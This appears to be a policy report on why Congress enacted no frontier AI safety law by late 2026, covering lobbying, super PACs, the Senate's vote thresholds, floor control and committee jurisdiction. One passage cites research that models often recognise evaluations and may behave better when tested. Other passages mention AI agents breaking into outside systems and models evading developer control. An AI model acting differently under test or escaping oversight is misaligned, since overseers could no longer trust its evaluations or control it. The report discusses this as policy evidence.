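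| Nvidia | — | $0.64 million | almost $5 million | $4.7 million to September |
| OpenAI | $0.38 million | about $1.8 million | just under $3 million | $3.75 million to September |
| Anthropic | at least $0.05 million in the third quarter | — | just over $1 million in its highest quarter | $5.6 million to September |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $0.95 million | $1.8 million | $1.49 million by August | — |

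A dash means these sources give no total for that period. The 2024 figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes reported for 2025.

Even these totals vary by source. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the third quarter of 2026 at about $7.5 million, but the amounts the three companies reported add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, since Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two use the lobbying law's. Infobae also gives higher totals for Nvidia than the table does, at $6 million for 2025 and $6.04 million for the first nine months of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports $3.57 million for Google in the second quarter, whereas Issue One reports $5.3 million for Google's parent company.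 One likely reason is that a large company can file through several legal entities.

Lobbying disclosure forms list the subjects and often the bills a client lobbied on, but the client doesn't have to report how much it spent on each or which side it took. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a declared expense also doesn't show that a company got what it wanted. Some influence work isn't disclosed at all. Forbes Tate, for instance, advises an AI defense company on messaging without being registered to lobby for it, so its fee isn't public.

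OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent little on lobbying during much of the 118th Congress, so their spending is a poor explanation for the failure of the 2024 bills. Meta, Google and Microsoft already had large lobbying operations. Axios (2024) reported that in the third quarter of 2024, big technology companies lobbied on the annual defense bill and the year-end spending packages, which could have carried the committee-approved AI measures into law. But the companies had many other reasons to care about those bills, and the filings don't show what they asked for.

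### Super PACs and the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future, the largest industry super PAC network, launched in August 2025. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), it copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent heavily in the 2024 elections. One affiliate supports Democrats, another supports Republicans, and a nonprofit arm, which doesn't have to disclose its donors, runs advertisements about AI policy. The network promised in a press release to back candidates who wanted a "national regulatory framework for AI" (Leading the Future, 2025). In practice, it has favored light federal rules that override state laws.

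The network says it raised more than $125 million in 2025, and it began 2026 with more than $70 million in the bank, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Its main committee reported raising $50.3 million directly, according to HR NEWS. Four contributions from people at Andreessen Horowitz account for $50 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million.

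The network spent at least $54 million on the midterms, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, with two races still uncalled, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story. Many of the candidates were running in safe seats, which makes that record look better than it was. Several of the riskier bets failed. The network and a closely linked group spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost. Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana also lost, each with more than $500,000 in support, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

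Leading the Future had its clearest success in a primary for a House seat in Manhattan. It announced Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote New York's frontier safety law, as its first target and spent $8 million against him, and he lost in June. Public First, a network that wants stricter rules and gets much of its money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million on the midterms, including $15 million on Bores's behalf, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was therefore exaggerating when he told POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability," and Bores's defeat doesn't prove that money decided the race. Even so, the $8 million attack might have frightened members of Congress who were thinking about sponsoring a safety bill.

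Meta aimed its committees mostly at state politics. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that one, the American Technology Excellence Project, pledged "tens of millions" of dollars for state-level candidates. Meta set aside $65 million for state races, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which cites the New York Times. That money might have discouraged state laws, but we can't judge from the congressional results whether it did.

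The super PACs cannot explain why the 2024 bills died, because they did not yet exist. They could have deterred members from sponsoring bills from late 2025 onward, but this is hard to observe because members rarely announce a decision not to sponsor a bill. Even the candidates who benefited from the money did not reliably agree with the donors. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later endorsed state AI regulations that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails.

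### Research on lobbying

Political scientists have found it surprisingly hard to show that lobbying money buys policy. The largest study, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 issues from 1999 to 2002. The researchers found the issues by asking randomly chosen lobbyists what they were working on, and interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. On about 60 percent of the issues, policy didn't change. Differences in resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

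Baumgartner and colleagues also found that the side defending existing policy usually won, and they argued that existing policy already reflects the victories of the powerful. The study therefore doesn't establish that lobbying is mostly harmless, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. Frontier developers had no binding federal safety duties, so any developer that opposed such duties was defending existing policy. The findings imply that such a developer would usually win, perhaps without spending much. They also imply that most safety bills would fail even if nobody lobbied against them, which weakens the critics' case.

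Campaign donations do seem to help donors get meetings. In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a political group ask 191 congressional offices to meet with members who had donated to campaigns. The group told a randomly chosen set of offices that these people were donors and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when they knew they would be meeting donors. The experiment measured access but not whether the meetings changed anything.

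In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the outcomes of 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002 with the preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and organized interest groups. They found that affluent people and business groups had substantial independent influence, while average citizens had almost none. Critics have replied that middle-income and affluent Americans agree on most issues, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate.

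Much less research covers AI companies in particular. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture regulation, meaning bend it to private ends. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers consider, and thirteen described advocacy, including lobbying. The experts mostly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that put too much weight on some goals over others. These are informed opinions from a small sample, and they don't establish that a company stopped any particular bill. They suggest that counting lobbyists could miss earlier influence, for instance in Schumer's 2023 forums.

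### A divided industry

AI companies disagreed with one another about regulation, and some changed their positions over time. In the simplest version of their argument, critics overlook these differences and describe the industry as a single opponent.

OpenAI's position on federal regulation shifted over the period. Altman asked for federal licensing in May 2023. In March 2025 the company proposed regulatory relief in exchange for cooperation with the government, according to Exame. On 9 September 2026, less than two months after disclosing the Hugging Face breach, it called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Its lobbying that quarter covered cybersecurity tests for frontier models, frameworks for safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors.

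Anthropic drafted its own frontier AI safety bill. Its representatives were quietly showing the draft to lawmakers in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters story based on reporting by Politico. The bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain a "robust security program," a spokesperson told AFP, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports.

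The government's power to block a model's release or use would be much narrower, applying only to a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a cyberattack, the creation or release of a biological weapon, or a model evading its developer's control.

Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine the company and its models. The company could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. If the evaluators found an imminent risk of a listed kind, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. To suspend the model, the department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, DC. The draft would bar every other federal agency or official from suspending a model's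 development, deployment or internal use.

That last provision could be both a safeguard against arbitrary government action and a way for Anthropic to protect itself, because the draft would apparently make it much harder for an administration to repeat June's forced withdrawal of the company's models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier labs had done. But he considered it "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

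The draft would also override some state laws, including California's. Yeni Şafak says this contradicts Anthropic's statement in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate." The statement was conditional, so this isn't strictly a contradiction. Anthropic has been consistent if its own bill is strong enough to meet the condition, but Bullock's comparison gives some reason to doubt that it is.

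Industry support was also not enough to pass even a mild bill. In October 2024, more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to authorize the AI Safety Institute by the end of the year, but Congress let the relevant bills die. The industry also did not get the federal override of state AI laws that much of it wanted in 2025 and 2026. If AI companies controlled Congress, they should have gotten at least one of these.

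### Why blocking is easier than passing

The critics reasonably reply that stopping a bill takes far less power than passing one, because an opponent needs to win at only one of the stages between introduction and signature. NDTV Profit makes this point about Leading the Future, arguing that access to lawmakers can help a group block action or extract concessions. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, largely agreed. "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate," he said, and he advised supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition. So the industry may still have the power to stop safety laws, even though it failed to override state laws.

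Divisions within the industry don't refute the critics either. If Anthropic supports a bill and Meta or Andreessen Horowitz opposes it, the opponents may still win, because blocking a bill is easier than passing one. Disagreement can even help them, since members of Congress who would rather not act can say that the experts are divided.

Companies can also support regulation publicly while opposing it privately. In June 2023, a month after Altman's testimony, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. A company can sincerely want regulation in general and still object to a bill's definitions, penalties or effective date. Each objection gives negotiators another issue to settle within a Congress's two-year term.

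The people who speak for a company may not share its politics. While OpenAI was calling for mandatory rules, its president, Greg Brockman, was one of the largest donors to the network that had helped to defeat Bores. He dropped plans to give a further $25 million only after many OpenAI employees objected. A legislator deciding how seriously to take the company's call for regulation could reasonably have considered his donations, though it would be unfair to treat them as OpenAI's secret policy.

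The critics lack direct evidence that lobbying affected particular bills. Tanglis and O'Grady count lobbyists and clients, but they don't name a bill that the lobbyists stopped or a member whose position they changed. Lobbying may still have had an effect, since a private conversation with a chair's staff wouldn't appear in a disclosure form, but the critics' case rests largely on motive and opportunity. Both were considerable in 2025 and 2026, when the companies were spending heavily and the bills would have imposed real duties on them. They were weaker in 2024, when the failed bills included some that leading AI companies had asked Congress to pass.

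## Party division and control of the floor

People often attribute the lack of a frontier AI safety law to "gridlock," which can mean two different things. One is that the parties disagreed too much for any safety bill to get 60 votes in the Senate. The other is that some bill might have passed, but party leaders never scheduled a vote on it. In the first case, supporters had to persuade more senators, while in the second they had to change the leaders' minds or replace them.

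### Pivotal voters

*Pivotal Politics* (1998), by the political scientist Keith Krehbiel, sets out the theory behind the claim about votes. Applied to AI safety, the theory ranks the 100 senators from the one who wants the strictest duties to the one who wants the weakest. A bill that creates duties needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so it depends on the 60th senator in that ranking. If the president vetoes the bill, an override depends on the 67th senator and the member in the equivalent position in the House. Krehbiel called these members pivots. When a pivot prefers existing policy to any stricter alternative, policy stays as it is, even if most members want to change it.

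The table shows how many votes each party would need from the other in a Senate split 53 to 47, if every senator voted and the party kept all of its own votes. Democrats include the independents who caucus with them.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats needed if all Republicans agree | Republicans needed if all Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| End debate | 60 | 7 | 13 |
| Override a veto | 67 | 14 | 20 |

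A strict safety bill would probably have started with Democratic support, so its sponsors would have needed about 13 Republican senators, or 20 if President Trump vetoed it. Recent Congresses have reached the lower number. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) cites the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws of 2021 and 2022 as examples of what Congress can do after a crisis. Between 15 and 19 Republican senators voted for each of them. But President Biden supported all three, so Congress did not have to override a veto.

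Krehbiel's model also implies that disagreement over how strict to be isn't enough to cause gridlock. If existing federal duties on frontier developers count as zero, a senator whose ideal level of strictness is *x* prefers a bill of strictness *b* to no bill as long as *b* is less than 2*x*, because *b* is then closer to *x* than zero is. If 60 senators want at least mild duties, a mild bill should therefore get through the Senate. For the filibuster alone to stop every bill, at least 41 senators have to want no duties at all.

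### Control of the agenda

In Krehbiel's model, a bill with enough support gets a vote. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue in *Setting the Agenda* (2005) that the majority party in the House often prevents this. Its members hold the committee chairs and control the Rules Committee, and they use those positions to block floor votes on bills that would divide the party. Cox and McCubbins tested the idea by counting how often the House passed a bill that most of a party's members had voted against. This happened often to the minority party but rarely to the majority. A safety bill backed by every Democrat and a few dozen Republicans could therefore have had majority support in the House without ever reaching a vote.

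The Senate majority leader has less control, because other senators can force a bill to take up a lot of floor time. To bring up a contested bill, the leader usually files a motion to end debate on whether to consider it, waits a day, holds the vote and then allows up to 30 more hours of debate. The leader may then have to repeat these steps for the bill itself. Opponents can use up a week or more this way, even if they lose every vote.

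In *The Dynamics of Legislative Gridlock* (1999), Sarah Binder used *New York Times* editorials to list the issues facing each Congress from 1947 to 1996, then calculated the share on which Congress passed no law. Divided government, a shortage of moderates, and disagreement between the House and Senate all made inaction more common. Her later work found that Congress sometimes fails to act on about three-quarters of the most prominent issues. Her method suits AI because it counts issues rather than bills, and the AI bills kept changing.

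A bill may never get a vote because it lacks support or because leaders block it. A Senate majority leader who can count only 55 of the 60 votes needed to end debate has little reason to schedule a bill, so the leader may appear to be blocking a bill that lacks the votes. Distinguishing the two explanations requires knowing what members disagreed about and how leaders used the time they had.

### Should Congress have waited?

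Supporters of waiting to legislate doubt that anyone can test frontier models well enough to write the tests into law. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test transcripts from records of ordinary use. The best model performed much better than chance, though worse than humans. A model that can recognize a test might behave better during it, so a legally required test could give false reassurance.

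This is a good argument against making a model's release depend on passing a test, but a weaker one against requiring companies to report incidents or protect their models from theft, since neither depends on a mature science of evaluation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor incident reporting and transparency, even though they oppose licensing and are skeptical about superintelligence.

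Existing law also covers many harms. Hacking is already a crime, and people can sue over defective products. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, including product liability claims. The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) helps show when lawsuits are enough. They work well when companies understand their products' risks better than regulators do, as AI developers probably do, but badly when the damage could exceed what a company can pay or when victims can't prove who caused it. The catastrophes the frontier bills were meant to prevent have both problems.

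Opponents of early rules worry that the largest companies could afford to comply and their challengers couldn't. European privacy law provides some evidence for this. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used about 15 percent fewer outside technology vendors shortly after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect, and that the market became more concentrated. But that regulation covers firms of almost every size, while the FRONTIER Act and S. 2938 apply only above 10^26 training operations, so most startups would have no duties under either bill. The concern is more serious for licensing, because an established company could help set the conditions that its next competitor would have to meet.

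Part of the case for mandates is that companies can easily abandon voluntary testing. Google released a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later, and critics accused the company of breaking its commitments. Biden had used an executive order to make developers report test results, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In October 2026, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a framework that would write such duties into law. It calls for enforceable standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* (2026).

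Supporters of mandates point out that no one can recall a model's weights once copies have spread, or undo a deadly attack. Opponents can answer that laws are hard to undo too, since repairing one takes the same 60 Senate votes as passing it. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easiest to control early on, when people know least about its effects. Congress can reduce the risk of a bad law by making it expire, as S. 2938 would after seven years. On the whole, the case for waiting was strong against licensing in 2023 but much weaker against incident reporting in 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems.

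### Divisions inside the parties

Democrats generally wanted stricter rules than Republicans, but lawmakers were "all over the map" even within their own parties, according to Touchberry's *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (2026).

Among Republicans, Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could "self-police." Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina disagreed with Trump's claim that the dangers of AI were a hoax. Roll Call reported that he wanted the industry to design its own rules first, after which Congress could write some of them into law. Senator John Kennedy favored a kill switch that companies would control. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had drafted a bill to create a single set of national rules. In *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (2026), she wrote that it was "far past time for Congress to act" and accused technology companies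 of fighting any regulation that might cost them money.

Josh Hawley was one of the Republicans most in favor of regulating AI. On 30 September 2026 he proposed making companies liable for serious damage done by AI agents they had designed recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He also opposed letting companies write the rules or giving them an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. Offering either concession to win over the industry might therefore have lost a bill his support.

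Democrats agreed that Congress should act but disagreed about how. National Law Review notes that their proposals ranged from standards written by NIST to bank-style federal charters for AI companies, and differed on licensing, liability and taxes. Cantwell wasn't part of Klobuchar's talks with Thune and Cruz in mid-September, although she had given feedback earlier. Cantwell opposed both a light-touch law and overriding state laws with a federal standard that was too weak.

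### September 2026

The best evidence about floor control comes from September 2026, when public warnings gave leaders an unusually good reason to schedule a vote. In the second week of the month, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and might escape human control. Several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also voiced their fears publicly. On 10 September, a bipartisan Senate bill seemed days away.

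Johnson told CNN on 13 September that Congress should "not smother American innovation," and signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before its six-week recess, Solender reported. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on S. 2938, their Energy Department testing bill. They argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough," citing recent attacks by groups of AI agents.

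Thune told reporters on 15 September that he and Klobuchar were still working on a bill, not yet released, that he considered the "right approach," but he was unsure whether it would get "any traction." John Barrasso, the Republican whip, said he didn't see "a solution to the point that it's going to have a vote." He blamed the short schedule and other priorities. Cruz was preparing for a possible markup but doubted he could get bipartisan agreement. Several Republican senators said their policy lunch that day had not covered AI regulation in depth.

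Kennedy was even more pessimistic. He told Everett and Gold (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026) that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too. He planned to ask on 16 September for unanimous consent to pass his own kill-switch bill, because he thought unanimous consent was the only realistic option in the near term.

Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). He sent members home early instead. They had left by 18 September, McDaniel reported in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (2026). House leaders had canceled nearly two weeks of votes because Republicans were anxious to campaign, according to the Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers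 Take Final Votes* (2026).

The Senate stayed until the end of the month. By 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar were saying their talks were at a standstill. Cruz told Everett and Gold that he was frustrated and that "any markup would have to be during a lame duck."

The same day, Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Cruz objected, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) lists only Democrats as the bill's sponsors. But a day later Cruz also blocked a Republican bill, sponsored by Blackburn, that would have let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Because a single objection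 defeats a unanimous consent request, we can't tell from these episodes how many senators supported either bill.

Thune did give floor time to a data center bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make state regulators consider charging data centers for the grid upgrades they need. The House had passed it 417 to 3, but it failed in the Senate on 30 September, with 57 votes for and 43 against. All 53 Republicans and only four Democrats supported it. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reported that Democrats had signaled they would oppose it. Chuck Schumer complained that Republicans wanted the rules to be "optional, which means zero," according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*.

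Krehbiel's simple model does not easily explain this vote. Most Senate Democrats wanted strict rules for data centers, so they should have preferred a weak rule to none. In *Strategic Disagreement* (1995), John Gilmour argues that politicians sometimes reject a small gain because accepting it would take away a campaign issue or reduce the pressure for a better law later. Passing this bill would also have helped its sponsor, Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican in a close race. A mild AI safety bill could have met the same opposition.

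### The lame-duck session

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, but Republicans controlled the schedule until 3 January and had other deadlines. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December, and the defense and farm bills were unfinished, according to The Rio Times' *What a Lame-Duck Congress Can Still Pass* (2026).

On 30 November, Congress had less than three weeks of scheduled work left. Politico's list of priorities for that time, quoted in Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026), included permitting, college athletics and a ban on stock trading by members of Congress, but not a frontier AI bill.

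The election also gave Democrats a reason to wait until January, when they could write bills with less Republican help. According to Lau and colleagues, Lori Trahan was already revising the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. Her revision would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

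Leaders could still move quickly on AI when they agreed. Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, both supported adding limits on chip exports to the defense bill. The leaders had no comparable agreement on frontier safety.

### Were the votes there?

At least 12 of the 16 safety proposals in the earlier table had main sponsors from both parties, which suggests that party division alone does not explain why Congress enacted no frontier AI safety law. Republican senators who had sponsored, drafted or publicly welcomed some binding rule included Hawley, Kennedy, Thune, Cruz, Blackburn and Jerry Moran. But a bill would have needed 13 Republican votes even if every Democrat had supported it, and these six senators supported different rules.

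Sponsoring a bill also takes little effort, and a member can sponsor several incompatible bills without choosing between them. Gregory Koger's *Position Taking and Cosponsorship in the U.S. House* (2003) treats cosponsorship largely as a way for members to advertise their views. Leaders, however, have to ration floor time, and a week on one contested bill takes a week away from judges or spending bills. Bipartisan sponsorship therefore shows that some members of each party were interested, but it is weak evidence that 60 senators would have voted for the same text.

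Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency in 2025 and 2026, so divided government can't explain the failures of those years. But Republicans were short of 60 votes in the Senate, and their leaders could still keep bills off the floor.

The claim about leaders fits the previous Congress less well. Schumer was majority leader in 2023 and 2024 and had made AI a personal project, but none of the AI bills that the Senate Commerce Committee approved in July 2024 got a floor vote. According to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026), he blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg put part of the blame on his closed forums, which they had opposed at the time. They argue that the secrecy kept the public from seeing why Congress needed to act. Schumer also had other priorities for the floor, and in the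 2024 lame-duck session he used much of its time to confirm judges before Republicans took over.

In 2026 the Senate's main problem seems to have been a lack of agreement. Thune controlled the schedule and was helping to write the leading bill, so he is unlikely to have kept it off the floor deliberately. He and his partners never produced a text that they could put to a vote. Lack of time only partly explains the absence of a vote, since Thune used one of the last votes before the election on a bill that Democrats had said they would block.

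The claim about leaders fits the House better. A simple majority of the House could have passed the FRONTIER Act or the AI Kill Switch Act, but neither got a markup, and Johnson sent members home with nearly two weeks of votes left on the calendar. But nobody has shown that either bill had a majority. Roll Call judged in mid-September that no safety bill had "a critical mass of support." A discharge petition with 218 signatures would have been much better evidence that Johnson was holding back a bill that could pass.

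The next Congress will provide a better test of how much control of the floor matters. From January, Democrats will decide what reaches the floor in both chambers, but they will need four Republican senators to end debate and 11 to override a veto. Congress is therefore unlikely to change AI policy without the president's signature, as Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) points out. If the House quickly passes a safety bill, that will suggest Republican control of the floor stopped it in 2026. If the same bill then falls short of 60 votes in the Senate, the change in party control will not have been enough to enact it.

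## Committees competing for the subject

Most of the bills that would have bound frontier developers never reached party leaders for scheduling because no committee marked them up. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, thinks part of the problem is how Congress divides its work. On 24 September 2026 he wrote to the Senate's leaders that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane." *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) lists the fields he had in mind, from cybersecurity and biotechnology to energy, financial markets and jobs. If he is right, several committees can each delay a bill without any of them having to take responsibility for its failure.

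### Who has a claim

House and Senate rules list the subjects each committee covers, and neither list includes AI. Committees claim the subject through the agencies they oversee and the laws they write. A frontier model can be a product sold across state lines, a hacking tool, a target for foreign spies and the subject of a lawsuit, and each of these falls under a different committee.

| Committee | What it covers | Connection to frontier AI |
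|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce | Interstate commerce, communications, NIST | Approved S. 3312 and S. 4178 in 2024; received S. 2938 in 2025 |
| Senate Judiciary | Antitrust, copyright, criminal and civil law | Held the 2023 hearing on licensing |
| Senate Homeland Security | The Department of Homeland Security, the organization of federal agencies | One of its subcommittees is investigating the Hugging Face breach |
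| Senate Energy | The Energy Department's civilian programs and laboratories | Oversees the department that would run the tests in S. 2938 |
| Senate Intelligence | The CIA, the National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies | Its senior Democrat, Mark Warner, has proposed AI security rules |
| House Energy and Commerce | Interstate commerce, communications, consumer protection | Wrote the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws |
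| House Science | NIST, the National Science Foundation, most civilian research | Approved H.R. 9497 and H.R. 9720 in 2024 and eleven AI bills in July 2026 |
| House Judiciary | Antitrust, copyright, criminal and civil law | Would have a claim to rules on liability or antitrust exemptions |
| House Homeland Security | The Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency | Received the AI Kill Switch Act |

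Some committees have a stronger claim to the subject than others. In the Senate, Commerce covers both the regulation of companies and NIST, the agency that writes technical standards, so it could handle most of a frontier safety bill by itself. In the House, Energy and Commerce covers the regulation of companies, while Science oversees NIST.

That split may have affected what the House produced, because Science, the House committee most willing to approve AI bills, was badly placed to write a frontier AI safety law. It oversees research agencies, so it can most easily write bills about research and voluntary standards. A binding duty on private companies would almost certainly give Energy and Commerce a claim to the bill as well. Besides the bills in the table, Science has approved the CREATE AI Act, which would set up shared computing resources for researchers, and the AI Security and Innovation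 Act, which would give the standards body inside NIST a permanent legal basis. Neither had become law by November 2026, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, though Zoe Lofgren, the California Democrat who will probably chair the committee next year, still hoped to finish them.

### How drafting steers a bill

The political scientist David King argued in *Turf Wars* (1997) that committees gain new subjects mostly through precedent. Each chamber's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who advises on the rules, usually sends a bill to the committee that handled similar bills before. Sponsors therefore have some control over where their bills go, and they word them to reach a friendly committee.

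The easiest way to steer a bill to a particular committee is to choose the agency that will run the program. The 2024 bills that gave work to NIST went to House Science. The AI Kill Switch Act, which gives its shutdown power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, went to the House Homeland Security Committee. Choosing an agency can also mean giving up influence. Ted Lieu, the bill's lead sponsor, sits on the Judiciary Committee, according to National Law Review, so he can't vote on his own bill in Homeland Security. Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim have backed a permanent AI safety board in the Commerce Department, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*. A bill with that design would probably go to Senate Commerce rather than Warner's Intelligence Committee.

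The agency that a bill gives work to doesn't always determine which committee gets the bill. S. 2938 would have the Energy Department test AI models, yet it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Senate rules normally send a bill to the one committee that covers its predominant subject, and S. 2938 is mainly about what AI developers must do before they release a product. Neither of its sponsors, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, sits on Commerce, so they depended on its chairman, Ted Cruz, to schedule a markup.

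In the House, the Speaker names a primary committee for a bill and can send the bill to other committees for the provisions they cover. Those committees can hold their own markups, and the Speaker can set them a deadline. Their chairs often agree to skip a markup in return for a letter saying that their committees haven't given up their claim to jurisdiction.

Each extra committee adds a chance of delay. If a bill goes to eight committees and each independently has a 90 percent chance of finishing its work in time, the chance that all eight will is only about 43 percent. *One Bill, Many Committees* (1988), by Roger Davidson, Walter Oleszek and Thomas Kephart, found that after the House began allowing multiple referrals in 1975, bills sent to several committees were less likely to get out of committee than bills sent to one. Some of that difference is probably because broad bills, which tend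 to go to several committees, attract more opposition.

Party leaders can also get around the problem through the Rules Committee, which can send a bill to the floor before every committee has finished, and they often combine several committees' work into one text. Many of the largest laws of recent decades went through more than one committee. Multiple referral is therefore a serious obstacle mainly for bills that lack the leaders' support.

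### Disputes over who should lead

Chuck Schumer's closed forums of 2023 were the first attempt to work around the committees. Chairs had some reason to resent them, since the majority leader was deciding which experts senators heard. But the best-known complaints were about other matters, such as Hawley's objection to inviting the heads of the dominant technology companies to advise Congress. The forums may have delayed the committees, but they didn't take AI legislation away from them. Schumer's roadmap left the drafting to the committees, and Senate Commerce approved its AI bills about ten weeks later.

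The clearest public dispute in the House came in June 2026, days after Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published their draft. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, said he would look to Energy and Commerce and its chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, rather than Obernolte, for AI legislation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Obernolte had led the House task force on AI but didn't chair a full committee. Scalise's remark signaled to other Republicans that the draft was not the party's bill.

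Obernolte and Trahan both sit on Energy and Commerce, so Scalise was choosing a chairman over a less senior member of the same committee rather than settling a fight between that committee and Science.

Democrats didn't rally behind the draft either. On the day it was released, a commission of House Democrats said that it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue." Hakeem Jeffries had set up the commission in December 2025 and made Lofgren and Frank Pallone co-chairs because they were the top Democrats on Science and on Energy and Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission AI and Innovation* (2025). The draft therefore lacked public support from several of the people it most needed. But the commission said it objected because the draft was too weak, and much of the wider criticism was about its override of state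 laws, neither of which has much to do with committee territory.

In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Cruz negotiated without Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, who wanted a stronger bill. All four senators sit on Commerce, so her exclusion was not a case of rivalry between committees. It may make a bill harder to pass, because Cantwell will probably chair Commerce from January, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026), and could then refuse to mark up anything the three write.

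Overlapping claims hinder investigations less than bills, because two committees can question the same company without agreeing on anything. In September 2026, Hawley told OpenAI that a disaster management subcommittee he leads was investigating the Hugging Face breach. Blumenthal wrote to the company separately the same day, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

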